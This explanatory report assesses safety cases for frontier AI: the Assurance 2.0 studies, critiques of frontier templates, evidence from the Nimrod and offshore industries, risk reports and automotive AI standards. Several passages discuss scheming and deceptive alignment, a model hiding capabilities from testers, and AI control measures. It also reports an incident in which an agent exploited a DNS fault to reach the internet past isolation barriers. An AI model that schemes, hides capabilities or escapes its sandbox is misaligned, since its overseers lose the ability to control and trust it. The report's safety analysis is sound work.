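The three studies show that people can apply Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI and find real gaps, but how much the method itself contributed is less clear. The reviewers of DeepMind's case noticed many of the problems on their first reading, before the structured analysis began, and those with more experience of AI and safety noticed more. Going over the method the week before may have helped them. Experienced reviewers might have found most of the flaws without Assurance 2.0, but no second team examined the same safety case without it to test this.

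The numerical part of the method contributed least. The DeepMind reviewers weighed the evidence in words because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too similar. The two people who did this weighing found it a useful discipline, but its results were "not directly useful". Of the three cases, only the cyberattack fragment includes a confidence calculation, and its figures are invented. The DeepMind review and the RobotCorp trial did not reach that stage because Assurance 2.0 requires a sound argument first.

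None of the studies followed a real deployment decision, so they do not show that the method leads to safer decisions. Their authors also overlap. All three studies came from a taskforce that Barrett led, and Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the two from 2026. The RobotCorp team also took many of its objections to DeepMind's argument from the earlier review. A stronger test would be to plant known flaws in several safety cases and have independent teams look for them, some with Assurance 2.0 and some without it.

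## What do safety engineers say frontier AI templates leave out?

Feakins et al. look for flaws shared by many frontier AI safety cases, whereas DeepMind's reviewersscrutinized a single one. Feakins et al. survey thirteen documents, which they call the "alignment safety case" literature, from AI companies, the AI Security Institute, nonprofits and independent researchers. None of the research papers among them had gone through formal peer review. Most of the criticism concerns four works, by Clymer et al., Buhl et al., Goemans et al. and Hilton et al.

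Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. justify safety cases partly by pointing to the industries that already use them. Feakins et al. argue that this is a good reason only if frontier AI researchers also adopt the techniques behind those industries' safety cases. In their view, a developer that tests a finished model and writes up the results should not call that work a safety case. They still describe the frontier literature as "immensely influential" and valuable for thinking about deployment.

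Their individual objections vary in strength, and some fit one of the four works better than another.

### Starting with a finished model

Safety engineers expect a safety case to begin with the design. Feakins and colleagues find that frontier AI researchers mostly begin with a trained model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues say no other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions its engineers made throughout development, and tests such as bird strikes on a propeller are one step among many.

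Safety engineers say a safety case for AI should cover early decisions, such as whether to filter weapons-related material out of the training data. Another example is whether to build a model that performs better but whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is harder for people to follow.

The objection applies to Clymer and colleagues, who "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and mention only that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Even so, an argument that the developer found nothing wrong is an inability argument, whereas a control argument relies on protections the developer has built.

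The criticism that templates neglect the early stages of development applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues. They want developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they define development to include design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss through-life steps. But the evidence in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case comes from capability tests, outside experts and red teams, so its argument hardly covers the early stages, even though they are part of the stated aim.

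Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template covers the period after release, because developers have to watch for new kinds of attack, but it includes little about design. Hilton and colleagues discuss steps before deployment and ask how far current training methods reward deceptive behaviour. Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should address this kind of question, and complain that Hilton and colleagues leave it for later.

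Feakins and colleagues also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that such arguments matter more for capable systems, because a model's safety depends more on the people around it as the model becomes more capable and opaque. The two positions are compatible if Hilton and colleagues mean only that these arguments cannot be sufficient for a powerful model.

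*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by researchers in Australia and Canada, suggests why frontier researchers rely so heavily on tests. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. A developer that filters material on pathogens out of the training data still has to test what information about them the model can produce. A record of earlier decisions would show reviewers what the developer tried and why, but much of the evidence that it worked would still come from tests.

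Starting early also has practical advantages. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing as much risk management as possible before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. Frontier AI safety researchers have made a similar complaint, as METR did in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

### Thin hazard analysis

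Feakins and colleagues also complain that frontier researchers concentrate on a few dangerous capabilities and have no consistent rule for deciding which hazards to include. For instance, Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, and other researchers consider only models that scheme.

This criticism is fair about scope, because the six steps that Clymer and colleagues propose leave out every harm below the threshold. But the steps are still a form of hazard analysis, so the criticism is unfair to their method.

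Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the work to control it. They think AI companies are well placed to start one because these companies already publish test results and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. A system card usually covers one model at one release, while a hazard log would keep an entry open from one model to the next until someone showed that the hazard was under control.

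Developers could not determine from a log how safe a model has to be. In other industries, engineers can derive many of their safety requirements from regulations and standards. Feakins and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no well-established equivalent, and call this one of the most significant challenges for its safety cases. So part of what the frontier templates lack is missing from the whole field, and one developer could not supply it through better hazard analysis.

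### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Engineers record each measure they take to reduce a risk, and a named risk owner either accepts the residual risk or pays for more work. Feakins and colleagues think AI companies do something like this implicitly when they publish system cards, and want them to do it openly.

This is only partly a gap in the frontier works. Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1% and Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million a year both set how much risk may remain. Buhl and colleagues also say that a board or a regulator decides. Neither threshold comes with a record of which measures a developer tried, how much each helped and why the developer stopped there.

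Feakins and colleagues illustrate such a record with CBRN capabilities (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

1. The model has learned about weapons from its pretraining data. The developer cannot remove all of this material because there is too much data.
2. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it refuses dangerous requests. The method is imperfect.
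3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

The risk owner may then accept that training on human ratings has made the model more sycophantic.

The example shows how such a record would work, but it omits the remaining risk. The third step is one more attempt to reduce the risk, and nobody estimates what remains after it. At the end, the owner accepts a side effect of the second step. The example doesn't mention the chance that the model still helps someone make a weapon.

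In a second example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. For a relief valve, a tenfold reduction is the minimum for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The comparison is also too favourable to the model, because the percentages describe its behaviour in tests. A risk owner would need to know how often it schemes in real use and how much damage that could do.

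### A claim with no argument under it

Feakins and colleagues also object to the cyberattack template's claim that the system poses "no risk" of a novel cyberattack. The template uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, but it places the evidence directly under this claim, with no argument connecting them.

The objection holds for this claim, and the missing argument matters. Barrett and colleagues later worked out an argument about new kinds of attack, and it needed three separate steps that a reader could not have seen in the original diagram.

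But this is one claim in a larger template, and the rest of the template does use arguments. The claim's wording is a more serious problem, because no argument could show that a capable model poses no risk of an attack that nobody has thought of. Engineers argue instead that a risk is low enough to tolerate, and Feakins and colleagues themselves say that some risk always remains.

### Risk cases and hard standards

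The International AI Safety Report repeats Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. But Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases. They cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and say the original risk case was a replacement for the safety case.

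This objection mostly misreads the proposal. Clymer and colleagues want a second document to challenge the safety case, whereas a replacement would have to do the safety case's job. The Ministry of Defence's reasons for rejecting a replacement need not apply to their proposal. In its own standard, the ministry tells contractors to look for evidence against their safety claims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing a countercase, and DeepMind's outside reviewers wrote three. Feakins and colleagues are more convincing when they say that Clymer and colleagues give the idea little detail. Clymer and colleagues could also avoid the confusion by choosing another name.

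Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators could turn some safety case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should change along with the system, and that fixed rules would undermine goal-based regulation. But they also want industry standards for parts of a frontier AI safety case, like the integrity levels that carmakers use. Regulators could fix a test procedure or a maximum failure rate and still let the developer decide how to meet it. The objection therefore holds against a standard that dictates the whole argument, which is more than Clymer and colleagues suggest.

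### One safety case or several?

Hilton and colleagues divide their approach into components such as a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues fear that this will split up decisions that affect one another. For example, a developer might tolerate dangerous knowledge after pretraining because it expects later training to suppress it, while the team responsible for later training assumes that the worst material is already gone. Each safety case could look sound on its own even though neither team has dealt with the danger.

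Dividing a safety case carries a real risk, but it is ordinary engineering practice. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases often include both component and system analyses, and the BIG argument has separate modules. Their objection also conflicts with their main one. Hilton and colleagues are among the few frontier researchers to propose a safety argument for pretraining, which is the kind of early work Feakins and colleagues want more of. The useful version of their objection would require stating and checking the assumptions that the analysis of each component makes about the others.

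### The critics' own safety case

Feakins and colleagues also wrote a small safety case in GSN to show what they would prefer. It starts with the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and covers two hazardous events:

- Goal: The system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
  - Deceptive alignment
    - Controls during development, with evidence
    - Controls at deployment, with evidence
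    - Controls after deployment, with evidence
  - CBRN capabilities
    - Controls during development, with evidence
    - Controls at deployment, with evidence
    - Controls after deployment, with evidence

The division into three periods is the main improvement on the frontier templates. It lets a reviewer see at once if a developer has monitoring in place but made no attempt to deal with the hazard during training. The templates have no comparable place to address this.

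The evidence comes from published research. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite:

- an experiment on filtering pretraining data;
- a study of classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, which red teams attacked for thousands of hours;
- Petri, a tool from Anthropic for auditing a model's behaviour;
- the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on reducing scheming.

They also cite an online essay on how likely deceptive alignment is, and one of the safety case sketches from the literature they criticise.

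This evidence is no stronger than what the templates offer. The studies come from different organisations and concern different models, so they show only that certain methods have helped in some cases. A safety case needs results for the system it covers. Goemans and colleagues leave spaces for developers to add such results, and DeepMind's scheming argument reported sixteen tests on Gemini, although those tests were weaker than they looked.

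The case study by Feakins and colleagues also has some of the faults they find elsewhere. They put evidence directly under each goal, which GSN allows, but they don't explain why a result on filtering data shows that a particular model is safe. Their top goal uses the word "catastrophic", which again leaves unclear which harms count. They also examine only two hazardous events, though they admit there are many. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask for a side-claim that no other event could cause a catastrophe, and nobody could support that claim from this example.

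Feakins and colleagues also don't discuss how their two hazardous events interact. A deceptively aligned model might hide its CBRN capabilities from testers, so the evidence about those capabilities is only as reliable as the evidence against deception. They accuse Hilton and colleagues of overlooking this kind of connection between parts.

They present the example as a basic illustration built from theoretical sketches, and they intend to develop it. It supports their claim that engineers' notation can accommodate frontier risks, but it does not show that using the notation would make a developer's argument more convincing.

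### Templates from a wider literature

In January 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, offered a different remedy. It reviewed existing safety cases for AI and classified their parts. It found that teams use the same terms differently, so one team's "robustness claim" may have little in common with another's.

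They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven. A comparative argument, for example, measures the system against something else, and a normative argument appeals to a rule or standard. Evidence includes test results, expert opinion, formal proofs and records of real use. The types can overlap, and one safety case may combine several.

The researchers then assemble these parts into templates and four patterns for common problems:

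- arguing from capabilities that developers discover through testing;
- comparing risks when nobody knows the correct answers;
- keeping the safety case valid when the model changes;
- deciding whether a risk is below an agreed threshold.

Several of these proposals respond to the objections of Feakins and colleagues. The developer would begin the safety case at the design stage, using the results of a risk assessment, and update it after each round of testing. Every claim would need an argument linking it to evidence. The researchers also propose software to help developers write safety cases, a validator for government bodies or accredited reviewers, and a shared registry of approved cases.

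The comparative pattern is risky when the existing system was never properly assessed. The researchers' case study is a government system that evaluates tenders, the bids companies submit for public contracts. If officials argued that such a system was no worse than the staff who used to do the work, but nobody had measured how often the staff were wrong, the comparison would do little to show whether either was good enough. The researchers acknowledge that many existing systems were never formally certified, and that comparing a new system with one of them weakens the deductive basis of the argument.

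The Australian and Canadian researchers also disagree with Feakins and colleagues about how much of traditional practice will transfer to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues describe the basic methods of traditional practice as independent of any technology. The Australian and Canadian researchers consider traditional reasoning insufficient on its own, because it depends on a system whose boundaries, behaviour and ways of failing are known and stay much the same. But Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier AI, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Feakins and colleagues mainly want to keep the discipline of managing risk from the first design onwards, and the new templates keep much of it.

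### Red teaming, fine-tuning and architecture

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby instead criticized the companies' own safety frameworks. They said the companies relied on red teaming to find problems and fine-tuning to correct them, and ignored architecture, which means arranging a system's parts so that one can limit the damage another does. This follows from their view that engineers should trust a neural network as little as possible.

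OpenAI changed its approach after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. That November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes overlapping protections at each stage from training to release: alignment training, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone in time.

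A dependability engineer would recognize the safeguards described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Frontier models train without internet access, behind three barriers. The first restricts what a model may do, the second separates its work from the underlying computer, and the third cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Monitoring automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

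Researchers can also stop a job through a central system called Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. It works even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop. If Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier models' output also stops.

An incident on 20 September 2026 tested the barriers. An agent working on a search task found a fault in the settings for looking up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocks.

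So Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint no longer fits OpenAI's research stage. It becomes more relevant again as a model approaches release, because OpenAI then relies less on isolation:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for their work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
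| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI says that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research. But it relies more on alignment in internal deployment, where a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The company justifies this reliance with further tests, some of which replay records of its coding assistant's past work to see how the new model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably accept the monitoring but doubt the rest, because it still uses tests to justify trusting a component that nobody fully understands.

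Red teaming also remains important to the companies. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and revised safety goals, includes "world-class internal red-teaming". Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027 and completed it in October. Bloomfield and Rushby accept red teaming as a way to find weaknesses but object when a company offers it as its main evidence of safety.

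### What companies now require before release

The criticism that developers consider safety only at deployment has always applied more to the research papers than to company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development, whatever the company plans to do with the model, but only for models that reach the most dangerous capability level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, mostly covers released models and applies to internal use only in some cases.

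OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, covering technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

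The November document requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, but it does not require a full safety case. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may halt training or withhold the model if the evidence is not good enough. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

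As described, this answers much of the first objection. OpenAI also assesses during training how easy a model is to monitor, for example whether its chain of thought reveals an intention to cheat. That addresses the danger of unreadable reasoning that Feakins and colleagues raised. They would also want to know whether the company had chosen a more readable design, since these measurements come after the design decision that may have caused the problem.

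OpenAI conducts a separate review for each stage, as Hilton and colleagues propose, but it connects at least some of these reviews. Before releasing a model, staff review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use. Links like this would address Feakins and colleagues' concern about splitting up a safety case.

Companies have also become more explicit about residual risk. Under its governance framework, OpenAI must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and any "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which an Assurance 2.0 user would recognise as possible defeaters. OpenAI also adds a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous when tests cannot rule out that it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover residual risk.

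OpenAI's criteria define severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but they set no maximum probability for such an incident. Instead, company leaders make an overall judgement about what chance is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and others affected should help decide how much risk to tolerate, and this part of their objection still stands.

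The complaint about hazard analysis still applies more than the others. OpenAI's governance framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Within most of these, OpenAI ranks models by what they can do. It describes its approach to manipulation and most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. Google similarly treats a model as an acceptable risk if it is below all of the company's capability thresholds. A safety case might therefore leave out a hazard that no threshold describes.

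OpenAI expects monitoring of the deployed system to work better against manipulation than testing the model beforehand, because influence campaigns depend on how people use a model. Safety engineers would endorse that conclusion. The same is true of many lesser harms, including the hospital's missing allergy, which falls outside all four categories.

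## Do safety cases have a record that justifies borrowing them?

Much of the engineers' advice to AI developers is to follow established practice more closely. But engineers have argued for years about whether that practice makes anything safer, and nobody has measured its effect on accidents. Some frontier AI safety researchers share these doubts and would prefer companies to publish reports on the risks they find.

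### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The engineers who finished the fleet's safety case eighteen months earlier had not dealt with this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009; quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

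Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, explains how the Nimrod safety case went wrong. The aircraft's original manufacturers wrote all of it. The crews and engineers who worked with Nimrods every day had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks still lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

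Other industries had similar problems. Several years before the Nimrod fire, a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Tim Kelly, a York researcher who did much of the early work on safety case methods, listed seven common traps in 2008. One is "shelf-ware", a safety case that nobody opens after it is finished. Another is the "apologetic" safety case, whose writers explain away a flaw because redesigning the system would cost too much. An AI company that has just paid for a large training run would face the same temptation. Kelly also warned that a large, colourful diagram can make a weak argument look strong, and Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long.

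Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable". His review concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them in-house with help from front-line staff, and rename them "risk cases" so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues use the same name for a separate document that opposes the safety case.

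### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people wanted American regulators to adopt safety cases. Leveson (2011) argued against this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She later summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list.

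Her first reason is confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and regulators who read the argument are prone to the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

Leveson also doubts that regulators could judge every kind of argument a company might make. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted the companies' probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer.

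Even regulators with the right skills would need far more staff. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, and each had a postgraduate degree or equivalent training. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations.

Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway system, objected that every kind of regulation depends on evidence from the developer, who can always be selective. A company can also hold every review the rules require, keep perfect records of them, and still miss a fault. Leveson answered that a company following a required process cannot choose which evidence to give the regulator.

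The Boeing 737 MAX supports Chambers's point. Leveson cites civil aviation as a success for prescriptive rules, but regulators certified the aircraft despite its reliance on a single sensor. Prescribed analyses make it harder to skip a whole line of inquiry, but engineers still decide which failures to take seriously. There is also little experience with frontier AI on which to base the kind of rules Leveson prefers.

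Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety regime after Piper Alpha, accepts the danger of confirmation bias in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014), but says it is why British and Australian regulators challenge each safety case so rigorously. This is a good answer where such regulators exist, but it makes Leveson's worry about staffing more important. The defeaters and countercases of Assurance 2.0 are also meant to counter this bias, but they still depend on developers wanting to find their own mistakes.

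### Poor practice or a poor method?

Supporters of safety cases usually respond to failures like the Nimrod safety case by blaming the people who wrote it. Habli and colleagues, for example, think the greatest strength of safety cases is the habit of thinking openly and continually about safety. They acknowledge that without this habit, the work can become a bureaucratic exercise.

The difficulty with this defence is that if every good result counts in favour of the method and every bad result counts as poor practice, no accident could ever count against it. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at York, thought that safety cases, used properly, should work at least as well as prescriptive rules. But he was not convinced that any industry consistently used them properly, except possibly the railways. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles per hour but that everyone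 drives at 50, and said its makers have to stop calling it safe at some point.

A fair test would therefore examine safety cases from ordinary companies, which work to deadlines, use consultants and have a stake in the conclusion. AI developers would write theirs under similar pressures.

### What the evidence shows

Accident statistics do not settle the question. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they cannot show how the rules affected accident rates.

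Leveson later warned against attributing national accident rates to the type of regulation, noting that Britain's good workplace safety record began at least a century before safety cases. The same caution applies to her own argument that the industries with the best records, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive rules.

It is unclear which industries belong in which group. Peter Ladkin, another contributor to the discussion, found different definitions of a safety case in British rules for offshore oil, railways, nuclear power and defence. He also regards the documents supporting an aircraft's certification as a safety case. On that view, aviation's record counts in favour of safety cases.

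Disasters are also too rare for simple comparisons to show whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every 20 years, and safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of 20 years without a disaster would be about 37% if safety cases did nothing (e⁻¹) and 61% if they worked (e⁻⁰·⁵), so such a period would be only weak evidence that they worked. Counting minor injuries instead would not help because, as Wilkinson notes, they do not correlate with major accidents such as explosions.

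The remaining evidence is mostly opinion. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the idea that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

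Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill later studied how well assurance cases work. They identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases organise information better than conventional methods and make responsibilities clearer. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) point out in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that the study relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and the literature contained very little systematic testing. All three work on safety cases at York, yet they call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy.

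Patrick Graydon turned such claims into testable hypotheses, each stating that one form of argument gives a particular group more of some benefit than an alternative does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this useful but incomplete, because the result may also depend on the type of system and the setting. To hold these constant, researchers would have to persuade a company to assure the same system twice, by two methods, and few managers would pay for that. Companies also rarely share their safety cases.

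Another problem is deciding what to compare safety cases with. They use money and engineers' time that could have gone into other safety work, so researchers have to find out whether alternatives such as extra testing or a better design would have done more good. Nobody has answered this question for most other safety activities either.

Rae suggested starting with smaller experiments on reviewers. These could test whether an explicit argument helps reviewers find weaknesses, and whether telling them beforehand that a system is probably safe makes them miss more of them. Frontier AI researchers could run such experiments with their own safety cases, at far less cost than comparing whole systems of regulation.

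Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases, but note that practitioners mostly consider them effective. That opinion carries some weight, though some of the people who hold it have built careers on the method. The record is good enough to justify trying safety cases on AI, but not for a regulator to assume that a model is safer because its developer has written one.

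### Doubts about safety cases for powerful AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases for very powerful AI. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of producing a "high-assurance" safety case. He uses that term for a thorough argument that existential risk from a company's AI is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

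One reason is that the company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments. Another is scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is only about a 15% chance that the evidence about scheming will be very favourable, and even then he might put the probability of scheming at 3%. Developers would have to reduce the risk about another twelvefold to reach 0.25%, for example with control measures, and he considers even a tenfold reduction hard to justify.

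Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead without such a safety case, because waiting for one could take many years and ruin their competitive position. OpenAI suspended its most advanced training for eleven days in September 2026, which is too short to be much of a test of this prediction.

He would therefore prefer companies to write risk reports, which describe the dangers a company has found but don't have to conclude that the model is safe. He thinks experts disagree so much about the risks that gathering evidence would be more useful than arguing for safety. He also worries that writing a safety case would bias researchers by making them look for reasons why a model is safe.

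Feakins and colleagues recognise this last worry as an old one in safety engineering, but reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development and so already does much of what Greenblatt wants. The Ministry of Defence's requirement to look for counter-evidence supports them, though a developer can meet it half-heartedly. Writing better safety cases also wouldn't change Greenblatt's estimate, which depends on whether the evidence will exist.

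Joshua Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, has also come to favour risk reports for the near term. Clymer thinks governments are less likely to require safety cases than risk reports, because safety cases take more work and restrict development more. But Clymer credits safety cases with improving understanding of AI risks, including problems that are too rare for tests to find but common enough to occur in deployment. Greenblatt fears the opposite effect, and both offer only personal impressions.

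Companies in many dangerous industries have to show that risks are acceptably low, but Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, does not believe this is normal where the danger comes from an intelligent adversary. Unlike a fuel leak, an attacker or a scheming model might change its behaviour to avoid an inspector. Shlegeris concludes that advocates should not present safety cases for AI as standard practice. One reply is that the requirement could still be worthwhile without a precedent, because it would push companies to do more safety research and make them less likely to race one another.

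Bowen and colleagues have a narrower complaint, that safety evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". They cite the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards for this. A developer might then test a model only before adding safeguards, or only afterwards. Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, since the ministry expects safety work to continue until the system is retired.

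They are right about the ministry's rules, but their reply addresses when testing stops more than how much it covers. A developer that makes an inability argument has little reason to test its safeguards, so if the argument is wrong, nobody will know whether the safeguards work. The current defence standard reduces this danger by asking for diverse evidence, and an AI safety case could do the same by requiring tests with and without safeguards.

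### Do risk reports avoid the same faults?

Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports, and METR reviewed part of one in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is essentially an inability argument, so it will weaken as the models improve.

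METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The report is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is low, as a clean result from a poor red team would be.

Anthropic also left some examples out of the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but the published evidence looked better than the full record, which is the effect Leveson fears from safety cases.

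A risk report has one advantage over a safety case: a company can publish it even when its findings are unfavorable. A developer that cannot complete a safety case has only an unfinished argument to show. But a company that wants to release a model has much the same reason to describe the risk as low in either document.

In this case an outside reviewer with access to the missing material noticed the problem. That fits Wilkinson's view that a safety case depends on someone willing and able to challenge it, and suggests that a risk report does too. But METR has less power than the regulators Wilkinson has in mind. A British offshore inspector can refuse to accept a safety case, whereas METR can only publish its criticism.

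## How do ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 treat a pretrained model?

Carmakers can already use ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 to argue that the AI in a vehicle is safe. Neither document rules out a model trained by another company, but both call for evidence that a carmaker can produce when it trains the network itself. Carmakers mostly cannot get this evidence for a closed language model, because its developer sells access but keeps the weights and training data private.

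### Faults, poor performance and AI

The car industry has separate standards for two causes of danger. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform too poorly for the situation, such as a camera that cannot pick out an obstacle in certain light.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. It also explains why ISO 26262 was not enough. That standard treats the specification as safe and covers only departures from it. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction, so engineers will not write a safety requirement about it. Engineers following ISO 26262 are also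 expected to fix every error they find, but no camera system will ever detect every pedestrian in all conditions.

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazardous event for severity (0 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). These scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which the level depends only on the sum of the scores, as long as none is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough.

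Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how this can mislead. In their example, a car lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature there. The event scores 2 for each factor, for a total of 6 and a rating of QM. Yet ISO 21448 calls for a further risk assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero. A carmaker might rate a voice-command feature as QM because the driver can always brake, but it would still have to examine how the language model could misdirect the car.

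ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*), published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and concentrates on machine learning. It sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project, but no detailed procedure for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. The two older standards still cover hazard analysis.

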